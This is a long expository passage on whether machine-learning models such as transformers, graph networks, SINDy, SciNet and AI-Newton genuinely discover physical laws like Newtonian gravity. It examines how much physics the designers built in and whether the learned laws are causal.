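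Take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 that advances 0.1 radians per step, or about 63 steps per orbit. Its last three positions are (0.995, −0.0998), (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.0998). The combination gives (−0.00999, 0), and the true acceleration times (Δt)² is (−0.01, 0).

The probe's score shows that the network predicts the bend in the path correctly. A network that extended the path in a straight line would miss the next position by only 0.01, but the force probe would fail. An R² of 0.999 allows errors of about 3 per cent of the force's spread, which here means placing the planet to within roughly 0.0003. However, researchers can check the bend from the network's predictions alone.

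The score also doesn't show whether a network calculates forces or uses another method. If the Sun's mass is known, two positions and the time between them are enough to work out the planet's ellipse. A network could work out the ellipse, move the planet along it and arrive at the same next position. The force probe would also succeed on this network, provided the network kept its inputs.

This objection is limited because accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a high force score. The 100-position network made better forecasts but scored only about 0.9. With a long history, a network has less need to keep the previous position in a form that a linear probe can read. The difference between 0.9 and 0.999 is therefore evidence about how the two networks arrange information. A short-context network that predicts accurately does have to compute the force or something equivalent, because the force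 is the only nonlinear part of the two-position formula. But that follows from the context limit and the accuracy, so the probe adds little evidence for it.

The ellipse scores are harder to explain away, because no fixed linear combination of a few positions gives the lengths of an ellipse's axes. The direction of the long axis is easier to explain away, because the average position over a whole orbit already lies on that axis.

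A similar problem affects a result in *JEPA-Anything* (2026), which describes a general-purpose model trained to predict its own internal representations. The model's internal frequencies were proportional to orbit size to the power −1.4991, closely matching the −3/2 in Kepler's rule for orbital frequency. But the simulated orbits already obey this rule, so any model that reproduces their timing will contain frequencies that obey it too.

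### Altering the activity as well as reading it

In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) used stricter tests on a simpler system. They looked for intermediates, which they define as quantities a network uses in its calculation other than its inputs and outputs. The force in the two-position network barely meets this definition, since it is nearly a fixed combination of inputs and output.

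Researchers trained 25 small transformers to predict the motion of a frictionless spring from its past positions and velocities. They then considered three standard numerical methods, each of which relies on a different intermediate quantity. One, the matrix exponential, multiplies the present position and velocity by a table of four numbers and is exact for any time step. The other two are accurate only for short steps.

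| Test | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best R² when reading the intermediate from the activity | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Largest share of activity the intermediate explains | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Networks that beat guessing after the replacement | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

For the last test, the researchers replaced part of a network's activity with a version rebuilt from one intermediate alone. The matrix exponential worked best, by about a factor of ten. When they rebuilt the activity for a different time step or frequency, the network's predictions changed to match. A probe could read all three intermediates, but Kantamneni and colleagues suspect the networks use only the matrix exponential. Artificial activity built from it alone produced similar scores for the other two methods, which suggests those scores are by-products.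 The evidence was much weaker for springs with friction, where the matrix exponential explained at most 16 per cent of the activity.

Researchers could do the same with the orbit network by doubling the force represented in its activity and checking whether the next position shifts by a further (Δt)² times the acceleration. They would have to do this in an early layer, before the network has formed its prediction, because changing the force in a late layer may just mean changing the output. Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes, so they have no evidence of this kind.

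In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) trained DreamerV3, a general-purpose world model, on videos of a frictionless pendulum, then searched its activity for a quantity that stays constant during each swing but differs between swings. The correlation between this quantity and the pendulum's energy was 0.967 to 0.975 in three trained models and 0.17 to 0.908 in six untrained ones. A correlation of 0.908 corresponds to an R² of about 0.82, so without scores for untrained transformers, it is hard to know how much of a transformer's R² of 0.9 comes from training.

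Bao also ran two stronger tests. In models trained on a pendulum with friction, which has no such constant, the correlation fell below 0.1. In the frictionless models, pushing the quantity back towards its starting value during forecasts reduced the error by about 3 per cent. Random corrections of the same size usually increased the error, though in one of the three models 3 of the 20 random corrections worked better than the learned one. The effect is small and comes from one simple system, but it is evidence that a model without built-in mechanics can learn a conserved quantity and that this quantity matters for its predictions.

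### Is a context of two a general bias?

Limiting the context to two positions leaves most of the law unspecified. The same limit works for springs, falling balls and motion with friction, because two positions also give a velocity. But Liu and colleagues chose two because Newton's law is second-order, the same physical assumption that Gruver and colleagues built into a plain network. *LaWM* (2026) also uses a second-order step and derives it from a principle of physics.

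Only a limit of two positions makes the network learn how acceleration depends on position. Two positions give the velocity but not the acceleration. One position doesn't reveal whether a ball is rising or falling. With three, the network can measure the recent acceleration and assume that it continues, as the rule 3·y(now) − 3·y(before) + y(one earlier) does for the ball. This rule is also fairly accurate for a planet over short time steps, though it involves no law of gravity. The limit of two therefore builds in the order of the law, but not its form.

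Two positions also aren't enough to determine the Sun's mass. If the stars in the training data differed in mass, a network with this limit could not calculate how strongly each one pulls. The network also needs the time step. Liu and colleagues used one time step, whereas Vafa and colleagues used both a week and six months. Over six months, Earth moves to the opposite side of its orbit, and the step formula is no longer accurate. The formula sets the combination of three positions equal to (Δt)² times the acceleration, but the first is 4 astronomical units and the second is 9.9. A single force calculation would not be enough at that interval.

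Even with the right context, a transformer may store only an approximation of a rule. Attention, the part of a transformer that combines earlier tokens, averages them with positive weights, but the rule 2·y(now) − y(before) needs a negative weight. In *Physics 1 -- Attention can't exactly simulate uniform linear motion*, Liu trained a single attention layer on this rule. The layer's weights varied with the inputs, which made a negative coefficient possible, but the coefficients were in the ratio 1.94 to −1 instead of 2 to −1. A full transformer also has feed-forward layers, which can represent the rule easily, but Liu suspects that the full model would still only approximate the rule.

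Liu and colleagues also describe locality more loosely, as the idea that recent events should matter more than distant ones. That bias would be more general than the one they tested, which kept their short-context network from using distant events at all. In the commentary, Liu calls hard limits on context undesirable for tasks such as video, where a model has to stay consistent over long periods. Liu suggests making some parts of the attention local and letting others use the whole history, or training on more varied systems, including chaotic ones that no ellipse fits. A context can be too short. When the video generator in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* started from a single frame, one of a double pendulum's two modes of swinging died out within about 2 seconds. That mode continued when the generator started from 2 seconds of history.

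Christou and colleagues tried a softer bias about time. They cite Liu and colleagues' work but did not repeat it, and their orbit transformers kept the 7,000 bins and the full history. They also trained some of the networks to predict how their internal activity for a planet would change from one frame to the next. They then fine-tuned each network on 25 force labels per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between predicted and true forces, where 1 is perfect. The average was 0.337 for the plain network and 0.544 for one with both the extra task and positions measured from the star. This is a clear improvement, though it comes from a single pretraining run, and 0.544 still corresponds to an angle of about 57 degrees. The force always points at the star, so a network that had stored Newton's law should do far better.

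Among the networks with positions measured from the star, the extra task reduced the average squared error of long forecasts from 0.203 to 0.140 in the first three training runs. But the drift in the planet's angular momentum, which should stay constant, rose from 0.45 to 0.73.

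## How much of the law the designers supplied

Liu and colleagues limited a transformer to two past positions because Newton's law is second-order, so they built part of the law into the design before training. The designers of graph networks and Hamiltonian networks built in more. A sceptic can say that such a network only fills in what its designers left open, rather than discovering a law. How fair that objection is depends on how much they left open, which one can count in simple cases.

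### A claim of discovery without physics

The dispute is older than these networks. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson published *Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data*, which describes a genetic search over formulas. The search method later became the program Eureqa. They ran it on motion-tracking data from springs and pendulums, and it returned formulas for the systems' energies and other laws. They wrote that it did this "without any prior knowledge about physics".

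Such a search needs a criterion for a good formula. It can't simply reward formulas whose value stays constant, because f = 7 stays constant for any data. Schmidt and Lipson instead compared how pairs of variables change together in the data with how they should change if the formula held. Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, proved that for systems with more than two variables the criterion as printed gives every formula the same score. They then worked out which criterion Schmidt and Lipson had probably used. For a position x, a velocity v and an acceleration a, it favours formulas f that satisfy

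v·∂f/∂x + a·∂f/∂v = 0

On Schmidt and Lipson's data for an oscillator, this criterion selected f = 0.5v² + 3x². The formula fits a spring with a = −6x, since v·6x + (−6x)·v = 0. Energy satisfies the criterion because of Hamilton's equations, so Hillar and Sommer conclude that the criterion already had mechanics built into it. With the opposite sign, the criterion amounts to Newton's second law and can find a Lagrangian only if the kinetic energy has a simple form. The double pendulum's kinetic energy doesn't have that form, and Schmidt and Lipson had found the pendulum's energy but not its Lagrangian.

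That failure supports the reconstruction, which is otherwise an inference. *Science* rejected the comment. But the criticism is weaker for a system with a single position. There the equation only requires f to stay constant over time, so the search assumes little more than that something is conserved. With several positions, the equation also requires the changes in f from one position and its velocity to cancel. Hamilton's equations guarantee this for energy, but conservation alone does not. Even then, the criterion does not contain the 3x². Schmidt and Lipson supplied a general principle of mechanics, and the search found the formula for one particular system.

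### Thirty years of the solar system

Lemos, Jeffrey, Cranmer and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, are more open about what they supplied. They applied the graph-network method to the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They took positions and velocities at 30-minute intervals from 1980 to 2013 from a NASA database. They trained on the first 30 years, about one orbit of Saturn, and tested on the last three.

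Their network rested on four main assumptions:

- **Location doesn't matter.** The network received only the displacement between two bodies, never their positions in space.
- **Orientation doesn't matter.** The researchers rotated the whole system at random at every training step, so the network had to learn this from the data.
- **Newton's third law.** The network computed one force for each pair and gave the other body its exact opposite.
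- **Newton's second law.** The network added up the forces on a body and divided the sum by a single adjustable number.

That adjustable number represents the body's mass. The researchers fixed the Sun's mass at 1 and fitted the other 30 masses together with the force function during training.

The trained network's accelerations had an average squared relative error of about 0.2 per cent, which corresponds to a typical error of 4 or 5 per cent. Orbits computed from them matched the true ones at first and drifted away after several months. The researchers then ran PySR on 500 recorded examples of the force function. Of more than 100 million formulas it tried, the one with the highest score was Newton's:

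**F** = −G·M₁·M₂·**r**/r³

where **r** is the displacement between the bodies and r its length. The network's masses were off by 9.1 per cent on average. When the researchers put the formula in place of the force function and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6 per cent, and the predicted orbits were as good as those from Newtonian gravity with the correct masses.

The mass estimates were worst for bodies that hardly disturb any others, such as Venus, which has no moon, and Saturn's small moon Phoebe, because only a body's pull on others reveals its mass.

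Lemos and colleagues are generous in calling this the first such network trained on real observations, because a database of this kind holds computed positions. Astronomers obtain these by fitting a model of the orbits, which already includes gravity, to telescope, radar and spacecraft measurements. The test was still harder than the earlier simulations, because the masses were unknown, the forces covered an enormous range and the data left out many smaller bodies. But it doesn't show how the method would perform on raw measurements.

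### What the assumptions leave open

Consider the force that one point body exerts on another, and suppose it depends only on their positions and masses. Each assumption reduces what the data have to determine:

| Assumptions so far | Still unknown |
|---|---|
| None | Three force components, each depending on eight numbers (six coordinates and two masses) |
| Location doesn't matter | Three components, each depending on five numbers |
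| Orientation doesn't matter either | One strength, depending on three numbers (the distance and two masses) |
| The forces are equal and opposite | The same strength, which must not change if the masses swap places |

The largest reduction comes from requiring that the law not depend on orientation. Rotating the two bodies about the line that joins them moves neither body, so the force must stay the same. A sideways component would turn with the rotation, so the force can only point along the line. Newton's second law then converts the force into accelerations and adds no information about its strength.

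One function, f(r, M₁, M₂), remains unknown. In Newton's law it is GM₁M₂/r², but a spring, a constant pull or a force that falls off as 1/r³ would fit the same assumptions, so the choice among them has to come from the data. If the Sun's pull on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass and falls off as 1/rⁿ, the year of a planet in a circular orbit grows as r to the power (n + 1)/2. Saturn is about 9.5 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year would last about 9.5 Earth years for n = 1, 29 for n = 2 and 91 for n = 3. The actual figure is about 29, which matches n = 2. On this count, the researchers supplied the framework of mechanics, and the part specific to gravity came from the data.

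The designers also constrained the law through their choice of inputs and operations, which is easy to overlook. The force function received no velocities, so the network could not have found friction or magnetism. With velocities, the same symmetries would have allowed force components along the line between the bodies, along their relative velocity and at right angles to both, each with its own unknown strength. Each body's properties were also represented by a single number, which left no room for an electric charge separate from the mass. In the search for a formula, PySR received the distance r as an input and could only add, subtract, multiply and divide. It could write r³ as r·r·r, but it could not write r to the power 3.01. The exact whole-number exponent in the result is therefore partly due to the choice of operations.

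### A list of candidate terms

SINDy, which fits a weighted sum of terms from a library, seems to need much less. In *Discovering governing equations from data*, Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015) say they assume only that a few terms matter. But whether only a few terms matter depends on the library. A frictionless pendulum's acceleration is −g·sin q, which is a single term if the library contains sin q. If the library contains only powers of q, the same law becomes the infinite series −g(q − q³/6 + q⁵/120 − …). The researcher must also choose the variables and the size of weight below which the method drops a term.

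de Silva, Higdon and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Physics from Data*, tested SINDy on the oldest example in mechanics. They had video of balls dropped twice each from a bridge near Vancouver, about 35 metres up, including a golf ball, basketballs and hollow plastic whiffle balls. Someone had filmed the drops with a hand-held tablet at 15 frames per second. The researchers assumed a second-order law and gave SINDy ten candidate terms for the acceleration: a constant and all the products of height x and velocity v up to the third power.

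When SINDy fitted each ball separately, most of the equations contained a force that depended on height, which doesn't exist. Two contained only a constant and missed air resistance. The researchers then added the assumption that all the balls obey the same terms, though with different weights. This removed the false height terms and left a constant and a multiple of v, as one would expect for gravity and drag. These are some of the results, with upward counted as positive:

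| Ball | First drop | Second drop |
|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | −9.34 + 0.05v | −9.44 − 0.03v |
| Blue basketball | −6.71 + 0.15v | −7.50 + 0.07v |
| Whiffle ball 2 | −9.81 − 0.56v | −9.79 − 0.48v |

The constant should be −9.8 for every ball, but the blue basketball's value in the table, taken at face value, implies weaker gravity. The weight of v should be negative, because v is negative during a fall and drag pushes upwards, but it is positive in 7 of the 20 equations for the ten balls. At 25 metres per second, the basketball's first equation gives a downward acceleration of about 10.5 metres per second squared, which would mean the air was speeding up its fall.

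Drag at these speeds mostly grows with the square of the velocity, but SINDy chose a term linear in v. When a v² term was added to simulated drops, SINDy missed it even in noise-free data. The earlier example, which used falling balls to distinguish a fit from a law, had no air. De Silva and colleagues remark that with air, the raw measurements support Aristotle's view that different objects fall at different rates.

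*Symbolic Physics Learner* (2022) reports that a later method did better on the same recordings. But the method's formulas give height as a function of time, so each one, like y = 5t², describes a single drop rather than a law of falling.

### Networks without mechanics

*Physicist's Journeys Through the AI World* (2019) makes the sceptic's point that when researchers build physical intuition into a network, they mainly test how well it learns, not whether it can produce a theory from scratch. The review cites SciNet, a network that Iten, Metger and colleagues describe in *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2018), as an exception.

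SciNet has two parts. An encoder compresses a set of observations into a few numbers, and a decoder has to answer questions about the system from those numbers alone. The architecture has no built-in concepts of force, particle or energy. The limit on how many numbers the encoder can pass on pushes the network to keep only the information the decoder needs. Given observations of a damped pendulum, for example, it stored the frequency and the damping in separate numbers.

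In the best-known test, the researchers gave SciNet the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from the Earth and had it predict the directions in later weeks. The network stored two numbers, both mixtures of the angles of the Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, so it had apparently arrived at a Sun-centred description like that of Copernicus.

For this test, the researchers let the network change its stored numbers from one week to the next only by adding a constant. The simulated planets moved in perfect circles at constant speed, so their angles around the Sun advanced by a fixed amount each week. Mars's direction as seen from Earth could not follow such a rule, because Mars sometimes appears to stop and move backwards. Together, the restriction and the circular orbits almost determined that the network would store angles around the Sun.

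With real orbits the result would probably have been different. Mars moves about 45 per cent faster around the Sun at its closest point than at its farthest, so its true angle does not advance steadily. The same restriction would favour an angle that measures the time since the closest approach, because that angle does advance steadily. SciNet also found variables rather than a law of force, and people had to recognise the variables by comparing them with angles they already knew. Still, a preference for quantities that change simply is far more general than Newton's second law, and nobody told the network where to put the centre.

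Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Newton*, tried to have a program build the concepts of mechanics as well. The program works with symbols and formulas, combining measured quantities into new ones and keeping the useful ones as concepts for later experiments. From 46 simulated experiments it built about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including Newton's second law and the law of gravitation. In their subtitle, the researchers describe the discovery as made "without Prior Physical Knowledge", and Peking University also claims the system is autonomous in *PKU Research Team Makes AI System that Autonomously Detects Scientific Laws* (2025).

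The phrase is also an overstatement for AI-Newton. Its designers specified the types of object, the coordinates, the operations for combining quantities and templates for the form a law could take. They also chose the 46 experiments. But AI-Newton started from less mechanics than the program of Lemos and colleagues, because it had to find the second law, which they built in. The stronger wording is still used, as in a commentary reported by Tsinghua University (2026) that credits a new method for networked systems with finding equations "without prior knowledge".

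### When an assumption earns credit

If "without prior knowledge" means without any assumptions, no method could work that way, because countless functions fit any data. Lemos and colleagues make this point in their own defence. Human discoverers had assumptions too. Galileo rolled balls down ramps, where they move slowly and air resistance matters less. As de Silva and colleagues point out, one has to suspect that air resistance matters before designing such an experiment. They add that a regression on measurements would give an exponent close to 2 for an inverse-square law, and that physicists such as Maxwell went beyond the measurements when they declared it to be exactly 2.

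How much of the law the designers supplied matters less than whether they supplied the part they claim to have found. Newton's second law holds for springs, charges and planets, so a model with that law built in must still learn how gravity weakens with distance. If the designers also gave it a library of candidate functions that contained only 1/r², they would have supplied that part too.

It also helps if a wrong assumption shows up in the results. Seabourne and Cicirello's network without friction did worse than a linear model on the industrial robot. But wrong assumptions don't always show up this way. For the falling balls, equations with drag proportional to v predicted the landing about as well as equations that also had a v² term, so the accuracy didn't reveal that the form of the drag was wrong. Lemos and colleagues say they recovered gravity only because of their assumptions. A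 direct test would be to replace one of those assumptions with a false one and see whether the predictions get worse.

The most convincing result would be one that the designers did not expect, which rediscovering a known law cannot provide. Cranmer and colleagues' formula for dark matter was not known in advance, but it came from a simulation.

### An unknown force between dust particles

A dusty plasma is an electrically charged gas with small solid particles floating in it. Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023), in *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, recorded the motion of plastic spheres about a hundredth of a millimetre wide in such a gas. (A journal published the work in 2025 as *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*.) The spheres carry negative charge and repel each other, but positive ions stream down past them and gather below each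 one, where they attract other spheres. The force a higher sphere exerts on a lower one can therefore differ from the force the lower one exerts on it. Physicists had approximations for these forces but no exact law.

The researchers split each sphere's horizontal acceleration into three parts, due to the forces from other spheres, the force from the surroundings and the drag of the gas, and trained a separate small network for each. They assumed Newton's second law but not his third. They also assumed that the spheres interact in pairs, with forces along the horizontal line joining them, and that drag is proportional to velocity. The strength of the force between two spheres could depend on five numbers: their horizontal distance, their two heights and a label for the size of each. This left more for the network to learn than in the solar system, where the force could depend on three numbers.

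In five experiments with 9 to 18 spheres, the model's R² on test data was between 0.991 and 0.996. Yu and colleagues note that this confirms only the sum of the three parts, and each could still be wrong. They therefore estimated every sphere's mass twice, once from its drag and once from its forces on other spheres, and the two estimates agreed well. As physicists expect, the forces between spheres were equal and opposite at the same height but unequal at different heights. When two unequal spheres were at the same height, the accelerations they caused in each other differed by a factor of 2.6 at every distance, which is what equal and opposite forces would produce if one sphere were 2.6 times as heavy.

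Two findings contradicted common assumptions. The screening length, the distance over which the plasma weakens the repulsion, varied almost threefold between pairs of spheres and was longer for larger ones, although theorists usually treat it as a property of the plasma alone. In the simplest theory, a sphere's charge grows as its mass to the power 1/3, so doubling the mass raises the charge by 26 per cent. The measured power ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 and rose with the gas pressure. At 0.80, doubling the mass raises the charge by 74 per cent. Collisions between ions and gas atoms, the obvious explanation, should instead push the power below 1/3.

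To check that the results were not artefacts of the method, the researchers simulated spheres that obeyed the usual assumptions. The model recovered their masses and charges correctly, which is good evidence that the unexpected powers are real. The screening-length result is less certain, because the model's estimate was 35 per cent too short when the simulation included wakes. An earlier experiment had already reported that the screening length grows with particle size.

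This is the clearest case in which researchers used a network with built-in physics to learn something about measured data that they had not built in. But they did not obtain a new explicit force law. To estimate charges and screening lengths, they fitted a standard formula for screened repulsion to the network's forces, and the fit showed systematic errors. The more accurate description of the force remains in the network's weights. *Sparse identification of effective microparticle interaction potential in dusty plasma from simulation data* (2026) searches for an explicit formula, but with simulated particles.

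## Whether the learned laws are causal

Yu and colleagues inferred the forces between dust particles from recordings of their motion. Predicting how the other particles would move if one were removed requires forces that are causal, like the ball's step rule, as well as a good fit to the recordings.

### Setting the inputs from outside

The philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl explain causation in terms of interventions. On their account, a relation is causal if it still holds when someone sets its inputs instead of only observing them. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of umbrellas. Open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them doesn't stop the rain. In Pearl's notation, P(rain | umbrellas closed) is low, while P(rain | do(umbrellas closed)) equals the ordinary probability of rain, P(rain).

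This account suggests tests for a learned law of motion. Take again the body A with a mass of 2, and suppose that B and C pull on it by gravity with forces of (3, 0) and (0, 4). Its acceleration is (1.5, 2). A causal law has to predict how that changes:

| Intervention | New acceleration of A |
|---|---|
| Add a body D that pulls A with a force of (−1, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Double B's mass | (3, 2) |
| Double A's own mass | (1.5, 2), because the pulls on A double too |
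| Switch off the pull between A and B | (0, 2) |

Nobody can switch off gravity between two real bodies, but an experimenter can unhook a spring, and a simulation allows all four changes.

A law can fit its data perfectly and still fail these tests. Suppose the heavier bodies in a data set always lie further from the Sun. A network could then use distance as a stand-in for mass, and its predictions would go wrong if someone doubled a body's mass without moving it. Cranmer and colleagues avoided this problem because their simulator drew the masses and starting positions at random. As in a randomised medical trial, nothing else could vary systematically with the masses.

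Astronomers can't experiment on planets, but the inputs sometimes vary naturally. On a perfectly circular orbit, a pull proportional to the distance r and a pull proportional to 1/r² fit the data equally well, because r never changes. If someone moved the planet to twice the distance, the pull would double under the first law and fall to a quarter under the second. An elliptical orbit reveals this difference because the planet's distance changes by itself. Passive data can therefore support a causal law if the inputs vary enough and no unrecorded influence varies with them.

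### What a sum over pairs guarantees

A graph network computes one message per pair of bodies and adds them up, which makes the tests easy to run. The researcher can delete a message to remove an interaction, add messages to add a body, or change the number that represents a mass. A transformer that reads a list of past positions has no part that obviously corresponds to the pull between two particular bodies.

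But the answers can still be wrong. Suppose a network's messages to A are the true forces plus an offset of (1, 1), giving (4, 1) and (1, 5). The node function subtracts (2, 2) from their sum and divides by A's mass, which gives the correct acceleration of (1.5, 2). If a researcher deletes C's message, the network computes a net force of (4, 1) − (2, 2) = (2, −1) and an acceleration of (1, −0.5), but the correct acceleration is (1.5, 0). A network trained only on three-body systems can make this mistake even if it has no training error. Training on systems with different numbers of bodies would expose the mistake.

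The solar-system network of Lemos and colleagues could not contain a hidden offset of this kind, because its last step only divides by a mass. Changing a mass is a harder test. The network learned the role of mass by comparing 31 bodies, each with one fixed mass, and was never trained on the same body with two masses. The mass estimate for Venus was also poor, and doubling it in the model would double any resulting error in the planet's pull on other bodies.

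### A planet nobody has seen

An unrecorded body is a more serious problem, because it can change the law a network learns for the recorded ones. Suppose the Sun pulls a planet at distance r with a strength of 100/r², and an unrecorded body, fixed 10 units from the Sun, pulls it with a strength of 20/d², where d is the planet's distance from that body. When the planet is between the two, the net pull towards the Sun is 24.7 at r = 2 and 5.69 at r = 4. A network given data on only the Sun and the planet can fit both values with the law 107/r^2.12. At r = 3 this law is only 2 per cent off. But at r = 4 on the other side of the Sun, the true pull is 6.35 and the law still gives 5.69.

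Before 1846, astronomers saw Uranus drift from the positions predicted in Alexis Bouvard's published tables. The cause was Neptune, which nobody had yet identified as a planet. Uranus had not completed an orbit since its discovery in 1781, so it had never returned to the same place. A flexible enough function of its position could therefore have reproduced Neptune's pull at every recorded moment, as if the pull came from the Sun. This is harder under stronger assumptions, such as that the Sun's pull depends only on distance. The Sun's pull must then be the same whenever Uranus is equally far from the Sun, but Neptune's pull differed at those times.

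When observations didn't match Newton's law, Urbain Le Verrier kept the law and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to explain the mismatch. Johann Galle used Le Verrier's calculations to find Neptune in September 1846. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that a planet or a group of asteroids closer to the Sun than Mercury explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for this planet, Vulcan, but found nothing, and Einstein's theory of gravity later accounted for the oddity. A mismatch between law and data can come from a hidden body or from a wrong law, and it may not be possible to tell which from the mismatch alone.

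Lemos and colleagues' network would probably not have revealed Neptune if they had left the planet out of their data. Neptune's pull on Uranus is at most about 0.016 per cent of the Sun's, while the network's accelerations had a typical error of 4 or 5 per cent, nearly 300 times as much. They included Neptune and left out only bodies they expected to matter little. They also write that the formula they extracted, unlike the network, can model the dynamics of galaxies. It can do so only if someone supplies the hidden mass. With visible matter alone, Newton's law gives the wrong speeds for the outer stars of many galaxies, which is one reason astronomers believe in dark matter.

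Gong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Inference under Hidden Agents*, present a learning method for finding all the interactions in a system with hidden bodies, a task they describe as under-constrained. The method guesses the missing paths from the visible ones, infers which bodies interact, uses that to improve the guess, and repeats. They tested it on springs, charged particles and coupled oscillators with one to five hidden members. Training requires the hidden members' full paths, so the method suits cases where a sensor fails later, but not the search for a planet nobody has recorded. They also describe an earlier method, closer to Le Verrier's, that keeps the learned law fixed and searches for the starting state of an unseen body.

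### What data can and cannot fix

In most of the mechanics experiments, the researchers gave the network the bodies' positions. A network that learns from images has to find such variables first. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that this is impossible in general without inductive biases.

Suppose two independent factors, a ball's size a and its brightness b, generate a set of pictures, and both follow the standard bell curve. Now define

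u = (a + b)/√2  and  v = (a − b)/√2

The mixtures u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve, so a process that starts from them can generate the same pictures. Yet changing the size alone changes both u and v. A learner that sees only the pictures cannot identify the real pair. The theorem shows that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any set of two or more independent factors with a smooth enough distribution (technically, one with a density).

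The proof assumes that the learner sees only unlabelled examples, and it places no limits on the process that generated them. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) acknowledges that real data may have structure that favours the true factors. To test existing methods, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 networks, using six methods on seven sets of images. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good networks without knowing the true factors.

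Even when we know the variables, we may not know their causal order. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that the same statistics could arise if storks bring babies, if babies attract storks, or if economic development affects both. Records over time help, because a later position can't cause an earlier one, but they don't rule out a hidden common cause.

Schölkopf and colleagues propose causal representation learning, a research programme that aims to find both the variables and the mechanisms that connect them. It assumes that the mechanisms work independently of one another and that most changes in the world affect only a few of them. Their example is the altitude and temperature of weather stations. Austria and Switzerland have different mixes of altitudes, but the way altitude affects temperature should be nearly the same in both. A model that predicts temperature from altitude can therefore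 carry over from one country to the other, while one that predicts altitude from temperature has to change. Similarly, data from stars of different masses would help separate the law of gravity from the mass of one particular star.

The programme is still largely a set of aims. When the researchers compared types of model, they gave only purely statistical ones a plain "yes" for being learnable from data, and gave causal ones a question mark. One later attempt, *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026), extends existing world models with a module for causal links and reports better answers to questions about what would have happened under other conditions.

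A more positive result applies to laws that the network can express as formulas. *Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data* (Morina, Scholl and Holler, 2026) studies laws that give the rate at which a quantity u changes at each place, ∂u/∂t, in terms of u and its slope in space, ∂u/∂x. The paper uses networks that combine fractions of polynomials with chosen functions such as sines. It proves that if the network can express a correct law, then the best-fitting networks approach a law that fits the system as the measurements become complete and the noise disappears. This is the unique true law if the problem also meets an identifiability condition, which is that no two different laws agree on everything the system was observed to do.

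Two of their examples show how much depends on this condition. In the first, the system follows u = (x + 2t)eᵗ, and its true law is

∂u/∂t = u + 2·∂u/∂x

From noisy simulated data, the network learned the formula 1.006u + 2.116·∂u/∂x − 0.005·(∂u/∂x)² − 0.535. The main coefficients are close to the true ones, but the extra constant makes the formula inaccurate in places. At x = 0 and t = 0, for example, the true rate is 2 and the formula gives 1.58.

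In the second example, u = e^(x−t), which equals its own slope in x. The laws ∂u/∂t = −u and ∂u/∂t = −∂u/∂x therefore both fit exactly, as does any mixture whose coefficients add up to −1. The network returned −0.982u − 0.016·∂u/∂x, which is nearly the first law, but the data fit the second equally well.

The two laws have different causal consequences. If an experimenter added a bump to u, the bump would shrink in place under the first law and move to the right without shrinking under the second. One such disturbance would be enough to tell which law is correct, but no number of measurements of the undisturbed system would be. Likewise, a push of known strength would remove the ambiguity that Seabourne and Cicirello's proof leaves for machines without motors.

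### What robust behaviour implies

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent chooses well after many different interventions on its surroundings, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects the outcome.

The proof uses the points at which an agent's best choice changes. Suppose an agent can take a sure 0.5 or bet on a hidden event Y, which pays 1 if it happens. The agent takes the sure payment at first. A researcher then tells it that a device will force Y to happen with probability q and otherwise leave Y alone, and raises q until the agent prefers the bet. If the agent switches at q = 0.375, the natural chance p of Y satisfies 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p is 0.2. The researcher then repeats the procedure while holding another variable, X, at a fixed value. If the agent now switches at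 q = 0.167, p has risen to 0.4, so X must influence Y.

The result depends on strong assumptions:

- The agent chooses optimally after every intervention in a large set that covers all the variables in its surroundings.
- The agent knows which intervention has taken place.
- Its choice doesn't affect the variables that determine the outcome. Forecasting fits this description, but steering a robot doesn't.
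- The best choice depends on how the surroundings behave.

Even then the theorem covers only "almost all" cases, excluding some finely balanced ones. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstructed model is approximate and may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough for an agent to choose well after such interventions.

Richens and Everitt conclude that robust agents must have learned a causal model. Their theorem shows that someone could work out this model from the agent's choices, but it leaves open how the network stores it. The theorem also doesn't show that ordinary training produces robust agents, and Richens and Everitt note that training can't produce them if the data don't determine the causal model. Current systems seem far from having the robustness that the theorem assumes. *stable-worldmodel* (2026)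 tested world models that plan actions and found that even mild changes to the scene sharply reduced the success of most of them.

### Changing the system or changing the network

Researchers use the word "intervention" for two kinds of experiment. In one, they change the system the network models, for example by adding a planet, and check whether the network predicts the result. In the other, they change the network's internal activity and observe its output, as in the experiments that altered the representation of the board inside Othello networks.

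Changing a network's internal activity shows what the network uses, but not whether the law it uses is correct. For example, a network might have absorbed a hidden planet's pull into the law 107/r^2.12. Doubling the pull represented in its activity would double the bend in the predicted path, just as it would if the law were true. Changing the physical system instead tests whether the network can predict the effects of that change, but a correct prediction doesn't show which internal calculation produced it.

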